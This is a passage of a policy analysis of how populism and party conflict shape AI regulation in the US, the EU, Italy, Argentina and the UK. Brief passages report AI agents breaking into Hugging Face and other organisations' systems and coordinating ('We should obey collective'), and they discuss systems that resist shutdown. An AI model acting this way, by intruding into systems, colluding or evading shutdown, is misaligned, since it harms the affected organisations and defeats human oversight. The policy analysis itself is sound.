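These laws probably have causes besides deadlock. Wiener began work on frontier rules when Congress had barely considered the subject, and California often regulates before the federal government does. But deadlock protected the laws, because California could not have enforced SB 53 if Congress had passed a moratorium in 2025.

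Further state laws are likely. The November elections brought Democrats to 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and gave them full control of six more states. They also won the attorney general's office in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas.

### The Utah and Colorado retreats

HB 286 failed at least partly because the White House opposed it. Its author, Doug Fiefia, a former technology sales manager at Google, had got it through a state House committee without a dissenting vote. On 12 February the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate, where Republicans have a large majority. Despite his dispute with the White House, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican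 primary in June, by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. He plans to reintroduce the proposal.

Colorado retreated on a law about discrimination rather than frontier safety. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement that relies mainly on telling people when such a system is in use. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

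Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the old law, but Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled. The lawsuits may have helped persuade legislators, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Governor Polis had voiced doubts about the law when he signed it and the legislature had already postponed its start in 2025. Business lobbying and the governor's doubts might have led the state to scale back the law in much the same way without federal pressure.

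### Washington's response to the states

Republicans first tried to block state AI laws by putting a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. The Senate can pass such a bill with a simple majority, so it could not be filibustered. The House approved the moratorium, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Obernolte later called it a "messaging amendment" that its authors had never expected to get out of committee, and said he was "flabbergasted" when the House passed it.

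The vote overstates senators' opposition to the moratorium. Even its main champion, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed and defeat was certain. Still, supporters could not find 50 votes in a Senate that their own party controlled, so the defeat was not a case of a minority blocking a majority.

After the attempt with the defence bill also failed, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for a federal broadband programme's funding for purposes other than building networks. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

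On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about state AI laws. The statement proposed that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The vote is little evidence of agreement between the parties, because Trump had fired the commission's Democrats.

These measures have the same legal weakness. Under the US Constitution, federal statutes, treaties and valid regulations override state law. An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot cancel a state law by itself. A policy statement sets out how an agency reads a statute, and a court can disagree with it. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to preempt state AI laws. The administration has a better argument where it can show that a company cannot obey both a federal statute and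 a state law. That will be hard with laws like SB 53, since no federal statute forbids a developer from publishing a safety plan.

The order can still influence states without a court victory. A legislature may soften its bill if it expects a lawsuit and fears losing broadband money, and a small state has more to fear than California does.

### One rulebook or fifty

The technology industry objects to differing state rules on grounds of cost. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard that companies can follow everywhere. The group's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade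 Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. The bills cover AI of every kind, and very few of those that passed concern frontier safety. Where state laws differ only in strictness, a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, a frontier developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both New York's deadline and California's ordinary one. Following the strictest law costs more than obeying a lax national rule, but it doesn't require a separate compliance department for each state.

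The industry's complaint is stronger when laws contradict each other. At a debate on 1 December, Schruers cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting them from collecting the information needed to do so. He also worried that states would define AI products differently, which would hurt small firms most. Frontier laws mostly avoid this harm to small firms by placing their heaviest duties on companies with large revenues.

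State lawmakers reply that Congress hasn't given them anything to defer to. Fiefia argued at the same debate that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He was also one of 203 legislators from 42 states who signed a letter against the June draft's three-year freeze. The signatories predicted that technology companies would use the freeze in court to challenge laws it wasn't meant to cover. In December he was still criticising the freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI", although the FRONTIER Act as introduced doesn't contain it.

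But Fiefia also accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which is close to what the FRONTIER Act and his own Utah bill cover. His position makes most sense if he means that states should act until Congress does, and give way once the federal rules are at least as good. Butler likewise wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but doubted it would be comprehensive.

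### Where the parties divide

The parties disagree least about the duties themselves. In Congress, Republicans and Democrats jointly sponsored legislation on audits and incident reports, and a Utah Republican proposed much the same reporting rules as a California Democrat. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena's audience that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey cited by Hendrix, majorities in both parties said the government had done too little to regulate AI, though the share was larger among Democrats (77 percent) than Republicans (53 percent).

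Federal preemption of state AI laws divides both parties. Three House Democrats put their names to a bill that would displace state frontier laws, while Lieu and other Democrats rejected the draft it was based on. Among Republicans, the White House and House leaders want to restrain the states, but many state legislators oppose this. Lobbying explains the push for preemption at least as well as partisanship does, since the industry asked for one national standard and a Republican administration pursued it even against a Republican legislature. Populism explains very little of the push, because a ban on state laws is hard to present as the will of the people when voters in both parties want more regulation.

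The conflict follows party lines more closely among those who hold power. All three states with frontier laws have Democratic governments, and a Republican administration's Justice Department is challenging state laws. When Trump called for preemption in November 2025, he complained of "DEI ideology" in AI models, referring to diversity programmes that Republican voters already disliked but that were unrelated to catastrophic risk. Trahan dropped her support for broad preemption only after her party had won Congress, though her allies had been pressing her to do so since June.

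These positions could reverse. In December 2025 Lieu said that federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". If a Democrat becomes president in 2029, Democrats may find a single national rule more attractive, and Republican states may defend their right to write their own.

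## What the rules cover and what they leave out

Public anger and party conflict can change what AI rules demand as well as whether they pass. Four questions help to judge the content of a rule:

- Does it address severe risks, such as a biological weapon made with AI or a system that its developer can't control?
- Can an outsider check whether a company has complied?
- Does it draw on technical evidence, such as test results and incident reports?
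- Can officials revise it as the technology changes?

A rule doesn't have to pass all four to be worth having. A law on electricity bills can be useful even though it won't prevent a biological attack. But if politicians pass only laws of that kind, nobody oversees the worst risks. On the last question, a rule should be easy to revise, but through a known procedure and in response to evidence. A rule that a president can drop for any reason doesn't meet that standard.

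### The order against "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, covers only the large language models that federal agencies buy. The order's text, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets two principles for them. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion.

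The order supports this with three anecdotes about how models treat race or gender. In one, an image generator changed the race or sex of the Pope and the Vikings. In another, a model said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a hypothetical nuclear apocalypse. None of the three involves a model helping to make a weapon, hack a system or escape control.

The order adds duties for companies, so ordinary deregulation can't explain it. Polarisation explains it better, because the parties were already fighting over DEI. Officials also promoted the order in partly populist terms. In January 2026 Hegseth promised that the Pentagon would not build "chatbots for an Ivy League faculty lounge", as Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution recalls in Nextgov's *The Pentagon’s ‘woke AI’ problem* (2026).

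The details became milder as officials put the order into practice. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued instructions to agencies in December 2025. The instructions, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeat the neutrality principle almost word for word but leave out "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, model documentation, user guides and a way to report biased answers. For riskier uses they can also ask for system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and the results of bias tests. An agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to fix a violation. The instructions expire after two years unless the budget director extends them.

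The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, raised DEI again in a draft contract clause published in March 2026. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the draft let the government suspend a model until satisfied and charge the contractor for removing it. Industry objected, and the agency published a revised clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists an exception for trade secrets, a cap on removal costs and a chance to fix problems before termination. Lobbying therefore clearly affected the details of a rule that began in a partisan dispute.

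The Pentagon followed in the autumn with contract requirements. Its contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect answer, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

Compliance is hard to check. The order forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments, but a biased answer doesn't show that anyone intended the bias. Vendors can also satisfy the neutrality principle partly by disclosing their ideological choices, so a slanted model with a published system prompt might pass. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that because people disagree about what counts as political bias, whoever applies the standard can use contracts to discipline developers whose politics they dislike.

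The government's treatment of Grok, the model made by Musk's xAI, supports this worry. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, notes that vendors evaluate themselves, that complaints usually go to the vendor, and that agencies need to change existing contracts only where "practicable". Her organisation was part of a coalition that told the budget office Grok had produced conspiracy theories and Holocaust denial talking points. The administration kept expanding Grok's use, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than 3 million people. Hickok is a party to this dispute, but a neutrality rule that ignored such a complaint would be hard to defend.

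### Did companies change their models?

There is little sign that the order moved the industry to the right. In late 2025, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots and compared the answers with earlier results. The mainstream chatbots still leaned left when they answered. Grok had moved right on one quiz but came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other. *PoliticsBench* (2026) later used role-play instead of quizzes. On a scale from -100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39. Grok scored about -8, too close to zero to count as a lean.

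A model could also become more neutral by treating both sides alike, without moving to the right. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored successive models on how consistently they handled contrasting political requests. If the order had pushed every company towards neutrality, all the scores should have risen. From mid-2025 to the newest version tested, scores rose from 44 to 52 percent for Anthropic's Opus models but fell from 65 to 57 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 series and from 63 to 57 percent for Google's Gemini Pro. Grok's score rose from 51 to 68 percent and then fell to 48.

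Anthropic is the most likely example of a company responding to the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, refused political quiz questions that its predecessor had answered. In November, a week before the government's purchasing guidance was due, the company published *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which included a method for testing even-handedness. Fortune (2025) linked this to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". The timing is consistent with a response to the order, but Anthropic also had commercial reasons to avoid offending half the country. If Anthropic was trying to please the White House, it failed, because Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" a few months later.

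An owner's opinions can evidently change a model without any federal order. In July 2025, Grok's answer to a question about the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk, its owner, called the answer idiotic, and a new version the next day gave low birth rates instead.

The best test of the six main systems suggests that the government would struggle to measure neutrality even if it wanted to. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking the same question. On abortion, GPT agreed with users of every political identity, while Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and other users almost never, and it did not adopt the conservatives' views. Grok 3 accommodated both liberals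 and conservatives, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. Grok's average position did not change between the two versions, so an agency that relied on an average score would have missed the shift.

### The superintelligence ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act targets the most severe risks. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, they presented it in populist terms, as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building uncontrollable machines.

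The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause "advanced" AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

The definition of superintelligence is the bill's weakest part. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary for the public, includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also includes systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion could arguably cover models already on sale, depending on what counts as a broad range and which humans are the standard.

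Crowell & Moring describe more specific criteria in the bill, including whether a system can accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Testers can measure these abilities, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face might already count as superintelligent if meeting one criterion were enough. If a system had to meet all of them, a company could stay within the law as long as its system fell short on one.

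The pause has no fixed end. Congress would have to fund the agency, the president would have to staff it, and its officials would have to write the rules. Even CAISI, which is tiny by comparison, still had no permanent director four months after Fall resigned. A president who wanted faster AI development would have a strong reason to get the agency working, since companies couldn't proceed without it. But opponents of AI could prolong the pause by obstructing the agency, regardless of the evidence about safety.

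Despite its slogans, the bill gives experts a role. It would create an advisory board of AI experts, and the agency would monitor models for dangerous capabilities. The ban would need good tests to work, because somebody would have to decide whether a system fell under it.

### A rule for children

California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, is narrower and easier to enforce. It covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must tell the user at least every three hours to take a break and remember that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

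Such rules are popular in both parties. Making AI companies liable for harm to children was the only position in Toscano and Stone's experiment that helped both Democratic and Republican candidates.

| | Executive Order 14319 | Superintelligence ban | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | No | Yes | Serious harm to individuals, but not catastrophes |
| Checking | Hard, because people disagree about neutrality | Possible for some capabilities, but the definition is loose | Easy for reminders, harder for responses in a crisis |
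| Technical evidence | Anecdotes at first, and later vendors' own tests | Recent incidents, and later the agency's reviews | Operators must measure suicidal thoughts by evidence-based methods |
| Revision | The president can revoke it at any time | The agency can change its rules, but only Congress can lift the ban | The state legislature can amend it |

The children's rule is the easiest to check, partly because it requires less. Anyone can leave a chatbot running for three hours and see whether the reminder appears, but no comparable test can prove that a frontier model will never help someone build a weapon.

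### Why visible harms come first

Voters see electricity prices on a monthly bill, but they learn about the risk of losing control of AI mostly from experts, who disagree with each other and often work for AI companies. A politician can also point to the saving from a lower bill, but can't show voters a catastrophe that was prevented.

Voters also have more power over some harms than others. Sun argues in jasmi.news that people who feel powerless use whatever leverage they have. A town council can refuse a permit for a data centre but has no say over a training run in another state. So even someone whose main fear is superintelligence may raise concerns about a data centre's water use at a planning meeting.

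Lobbies and committees also already work on the familiar harms. Crowell & Moring's survey of bills includes one by Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, that would make data centres pay the full cost of their energy, and one by Mark Warner and the Republican Mike Rounds that would create a commission on workers. Unions and consumer groups know how to campaign for such bills. The safety movement had fewer allies, partly by its own choice. Sun recalls that when she told safety researchers in early 2025 about her interest in jobs, they said they didn't worry much about "short-term harms".

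All of this could happen without populism, since voters in any democracy notice nearby harms first. Populism may strengthen the tendency, because a rising bill and a rich company fit a story of the people against an elite more clearly than an unintended accident does.

The Hugging Face breach also made loss of control visible. Sanders's office could quote messages between the agents, such as "We should obey collective", that sound alarming even without a technical explanation.

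### Shutdown powers and self-improving AI

If attention to visible harms crowded out severe ones, Congress should have few bills on loss of control. By late 2026 it had several.

- The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced after the breach, would make developers keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. Homeland Security would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence about emergency orders, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).
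- Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist.
- Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator from Washington, has proposed that developers report loss of control, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe self-improvement.

Cantwell's reporting duty would be easier to apply than Khanna's ban, which needs a cut-off for when a model becomes "capable" of improving itself. There is no obvious cut-off because developers already use AI to write code and run experiments. They could still describe in a report how much of the work the model did.

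The breach explains much of this activity, but not all of it. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers above a computing threshold submit models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The energy secretary would have to recommend permanent rules based on the test data within 360 days of enactment. Congress.wiki's text of the bill lists "potential nationalization" among the options for managing superintelligence. Hawley talks about AI in populist terms and campaigns on electricity and children, yet this bill does well on severe risks, technical evidence and revision.

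Anger about local harms can also lead to frontier AI policy. William Lawrence, a Democrat from Michigan, won a House seat by opposing data centres in his district and also called for a pause in AI development.

Voters seem willing to accept some drawbacks for safety. In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, most preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz reports that more Republicans supported than opposed regulation despite that risk, though the majority was clearer among Democrats. But the question mentioned only one drawback, and people might answer differently if the rules also meant fewer jobs in their town.

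These bills are weaker evidence than laws would be, since none has passed. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that support for the Sanders bill was unclear. The parties also show early signs of dividing over policy tools, as Jacobson and colleagues would predict. The proposals for bans and new agencies come mainly from Sanders and Democrats. Republicans have joined bills on testing, shutdown and standards. One of these, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would set voluntary guidelines, according to Common Dreams.

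### Can populism correct oversight?

In *The Age of AI Anxiety*, Tran (2025) argues that populism can counter the industry's influence on AI policy. A few companies with enormous investments at stake have, in Tran's view, shaped policy against the wishes of most of the public. Divisions among experts made this easier, because those worried about catastrophe and those worried about present harms often refused to work together. Tran argues that populists on the left and right can break the deadlock because they don't depend on the industry's approval. Tran's example is the failed moratorium on state AI laws. Bannon helped to mobilise opposition to it by calling it a giveaway to Silicon Valley.

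Experts may also be too relaxed about risks that fall on other people. In a Pew study cited by the blog *Artificial Debates*, 76 percent of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Both groups may be right about their own prospects, and if so, experts alone shouldn't decide how much risk is acceptable.

*Artificial Debates*, whose author is from Hungary, argues that "ban it" beats a careful proposal in a campaign because it is short and assigns blame. A populist can dismiss anyone who defends AI as a paid agent of the companies or a useful idiot. The author compares the likely result to Prohibition, which banned alcohol for thirteen years even though many Americans enjoyed it.

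The comparison exaggerates how hard a ban would be to enforce. Anyone could make alcohol at home, but only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and their data centres are easy to find. The point about distrust is more serious. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Burns apparently lost his job at CAISI because of that background. A left-wing populist could easily be just as suspicious of anyone who had worked for OpenAI, and the agency in the Sanders bill would then struggle to find competent staff.

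The moratorium fight suggests that populists are better at blocking legislation than at drafting it. Their campaign helped preserve the states' power to regulate AI, though governors and state legislators opposed the moratorium for their own reasons. California then used that power to pass SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. The law's content came largely from an expert working group that Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047.

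### Anthropic's pause pledge

Companies also write rules for themselves, and these are the easiest to revise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their abilities outran its safeguards. It replaced that policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

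When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it gave the political climate as one reason for the changes. It wrote that governments had been slow to act on AI safety and that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Its less political reasons were that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had become dangerous and that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone.

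Competition probably mattered more than politics, because the new policy makes a pause depend on Anthropic's lead over its rivals. A company also has an interest in blaming politicians for a promise it no longer wants to keep. But the two reasons are connected, because a law that bound every developer would have removed most of the competitive disadvantage of pausing. Anthropic described a climate of deregulation and inaction by Congress, so populism explains little of the change.

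The Pentagon dispute probably did not cause Anthropic to give up the pledge, although it reached a crisis in the same week. Anthropic was refusing Hegseth's demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons at the time, and giving up the pledge did nothing to meet them.

The company still paused its riskier training environments that summer, after its models had broken into other organisations' systems. It can therefore pause without a pledge, but outsiders no longer have a published promise to hold it to.

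## Populist parties and AI rules in other democracies

The United States has had one populist president during the AI boom, so American evidence alone can't separate the effects of populism from those of Trump. Other democracies have populist parties on the left and the right, some in government and others in opposition. If populism pushes AI policy in one direction, these parties should favor similar AI rules.

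### What parties say about AI and work

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) compares what parties say about AI and jobs in 33 national parliaments. The researchers collected 1,514,950 speeches from January 2023 to April 2026 and kept the 19,411 that contained words related to AI and automation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro picked out the 5,317 that connected AI with work. It recorded whether each speech described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted to do about it. The researchers didn't give the model the speaker's party, though a speech can easily reveal it.

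The model's labels for whether a speech was about AI and work matched the lead human coder's in 97.8 percent of 538 cases, and a second coder's in 85.8 percent of 190 deliberately difficult ones.

Parties disagree mainly over whether the state should speed up the adoption of AI ("enablement") or set limits on it ("regulation"). Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2 percent were enablement, 21.8 percent regulation, 20.6 percent training and only 2.3 percent compensation for people who lose out, such as unemployment benefits.

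| Party family | How its speakers describe AI's effect on work | What they mostly propose |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about 90% of speeches that take a view, an opportunity in under a third | Regulation |
| Greens | More often a threat | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Enablement |
| Liberals, conservatives, Christian democrats and radical right | An opportunity in 80–86%, a threat in about a third | Enablement |

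The two party families with the most populist parties are therefore on opposite sides. The radical right's position is more surprising, because people exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties, as Anelli, Colantone and Stanig found for industrial robots. Its politicians have mostly talked about national strength and the danger of falling behind instead of offering these voters protection from AI.

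Being out of power explains some of the radical left's hostility to AI. Opposition parties are generally more inclined to describe AI as a threat, and radical-left parties rarely govern. But many radical-right parties are also in opposition, and they still talk about AI much as mainstream conservatives do.

The study offers little evidence about frontier safety. Its largest category of "regulation" was protection for copyright, creative work and the media, at 36.1 percent, and another 23.7 percent was regulation that speakers presented as compatible with innovation. Chueri and Törnberg sorted parties by ideological family and did not measure populism. They used only lower-house debates, so their American data leave out senators such as Hawley and Sanders. A right-wing revolt against AI like Hawley's may exist elsewhere without appearing in these figures.

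### The votes on the EU's AI Act

Votes on laws are better evidence than speeches. In March 2024 the European Parliament passed the AI Act, which bans a few uses of AI and puts duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It has separate rules for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the law with a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the stated aim was to fix problems with putting the Act into practice and reduce the burden on companies.

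The Omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. After a scandal involving Grok, it also banned "nudifier" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent.

The table shows votes for, votes against and abstentions. The 2024 and June 2026 figures come from two HowTheyVote.eu pages, *Artificial Intelligence Act* and, for the Omnibus, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The March 2026 figures are a count of the names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026).

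| Group | AI Act, March 2024 | Omnibus, negotiating position, March 2026 | Omnibus, final vote, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP), centre-right | 153–1–4 | 167–0–0 | 167–0–1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 129–0–1 | 101–2–3 | 114–4–11 |
| Renew Europe, liberal | 80–2–7 | 57–0–12 | 57–0–11 |
| Greens | 58–6–0 | 38–7–3 | 35–2–9 |
| The Left | 4–21–4 | 9–25–3 | 8–31–2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 38–8–13 | 74–0–0 | 13–0–62 |
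| Identity and Democracy (2024), Patriots for Europe (2026) | 41–1–11 | 83–0–0 | 20–6–51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | did not exist | 25–0–2 | 0–0–22 |
| Members without a group | 20–7–9 | 15–11–0 | 9–14–5 |
| **Total** | **523–46–49** | **569–45–23** | **423–57–174** |

The last three groups named contain most of the radical right. The Patriots include Marine Le Pen's National Rally and Orbán's Fidesz, and Europe of Sovereign Nations includes Alternative for Germany. The ECR is more mixed, since it includes both Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy and some ordinary conservatives.

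Parliament could have delayed the AI Act without the radical right's votes. In March, the three radical-right groups supplied 182 of the 569 votes in favour. If all 182 had been cast against, the Omnibus would still have passed by 387 to 227. In June, the three groups supplied only 33 of the 423 votes in favour, while the EPP, Socialists and liberals together supplied 338, and 57 members voted against.

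A vote on migration the same day in March did depend on the radical right. Parliament agreed by 389 to 206 to open negotiations on a law about returning migrants. The same three groups again supplied 182 votes in favour, but most Socialists and liberals were opposed. Had those 182 votes gone the other way, the proposal would have lost by 207 to 388.

The EPP had also worked with the right in November 2025, when Parliament voted by 382 to 249 to loosen companies' duties to report on the environment and human rights. The Patriots welcomed the vote as the work of a new majority that the EPP had joined, according to Brussels Signal's *EPP joins new right-wing majority in European Parliament, say Patriots* (2025). So the EPP was willing to pass deregulation with the radical right's votes, but on AI it had enough support from its usual partners.

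### Objections from both ends

Most members of the radical-right groups voted for the original AI Act in 2024, but by 2026 the groups complained that the Omnibus did too little to loosen it. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Patriots shared this criticism and that Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the ECR, said his group would abstain because of it. The Patriots also tried to get Parliament to reject the final deal, but lost by 468 to 135.

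If the deal had been rejected, companies could have faced the high-risk duties in August 2026, the opposite of what the Patriots wanted. But the Patriots could see that it would pass without them, so they could withhold their support in protest with little risk, and they had little reason to compromise.

The Left opposed the Omnibus for the opposite reason. Its members and the Greens accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the AI Act, though most Greens voted for the result and both groups welcomed the ban on nudifiers. But nine members of the Left supported the Omnibus in March, eight of them from Italy's Five Star Movement, which political scientists usually class as populist.

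Voting also divided by nationality, across party lines. In June, 57 of the 73 French members who voted abstained, including liberals and Socialists as well as Patriots (Szczepanski, 2026, *AI Omnibus*). No Swedish member abstained and nobody in the ECR voted against, so the Sweden Democrats, a radical-right party in the ECR, must have broken with most of their group to support the Omnibus. At the time they were keeping Sweden's centre-right government in power, and a Swedish conservative, Arba Kokalari, was one of the Omnibus's two lead negotiators.

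### Competitiveness or American pressure

The most convincing explanation for the delay is worry about European companies. The technical standards for meeting the high-risk duties were not ready. In the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, Kokalari promised entrepreneurs and engineers that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Machinery makers also got relief from overlapping rules. Kokalari's fellow negotiator, the Irish liberal Michael McNamara, gave a more cautious reason, saying he wanted legal certainty while keeping the structure of the law.

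American pressure is harder to rule out. The Trump administration had attacked European technology rules since early 2025, which is probably part of what the Greens and the Left meant by blackmail. But if the administration had dictated the changes, they would probably have helped American frontier developers most, and the rules that matter most to those developers stayed in place.

Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model falls into this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American bills. These duties began in August 2025. The changes that Parliament lists give the EU's AI Office more control over enforcement for certain general-purpose systems, but don't weaken or postpone the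 duties. The Commission's power to fine developers still began in August 2026. American pressure might yet make the Commission reluctant to use that power, and parliamentary votes wouldn't show whether it had.

The radical right may also have influenced the Omnibus without supplying the decisive votes. The EPP competes with these parties for voters and may have become keener on deregulation as they grew. The ECR Group's *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators* claims that the group "helped move parts of the EPP and Renew" on migration, and promises to keep working on economic policy. But it complains that too many of the group's improvements on AI lacked support, so by its own account the ECR had not yet matched its success on migration.

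### Italy, Argentina and the United Kingdom

Italy, under its radical-right prime minister Giorgia Meloni, was the first EU country to pass a broad national AI law. The Senate approved her bill in September 2025 by 77 votes to 55, and it became Law 132/2025. It makes employers tell workers when they use AI, requires parental consent for children under 14 to use it, and leaves court decisions to human judges. Spreading harmful deepfakes can bring one to five years in prison. The law also allows up to €1 billion of investment in AI and related technology.

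Under Article 3, the law creates no new duties for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the EU's AI Act. Meloni's government therefore left the regulation of frontier models to the EU, and as a member state Italy had limited room to do otherwise. Most right-wing governments would be expected to set harsh penalties for a new crime and fund national industry, so little of the law needs to be explained by populism.

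Javier Milei, Argentina's populist president, campaigned against the political "caste" but told business leaders at Davos in January 2024, "You are heroes." His main reform law, Law 27.742, offers 30-year guarantees on tax, customs and currency rules to investors who put in at least $200 million. In October 2025, OpenAI and the energy company Sur Energy signed a letter of intent for a data centre project in Argentina that could cost up to $25 billion, though the letter doesn't commit anyone to build it.

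Milei has been less libertarian about the state's own use of AI. In July 2024 his security ministry set up a unit whose tasks include using old crime data to predict future crimes.

The 30-year guarantee is also a partial counterexample to the idea that populists make rules unstable. Milei wanted to prevent later governments from undoing his policy because investors remember how often Argentina has changed its rules. A hostile successor might still overturn the guarantee.

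The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law, even though populists are not in power. A Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Labour had promised in its manifesto "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. The institute still depends largely on developers' voluntary cooperation.

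In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. If so, American populism may have affected British law indirectly, but ministers also wanted investment and might have hesitated under any American president.

Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party, has promised to repeal the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children. This is its best-known promise on technology law, made in July 2025 and presented as a defence of free speech. Repeal would affect some chatbots that the act covers, but the promise does not address how a Reform government would test frontier models or whether it would keep the AI Security Institute.

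### What people want in seven countries

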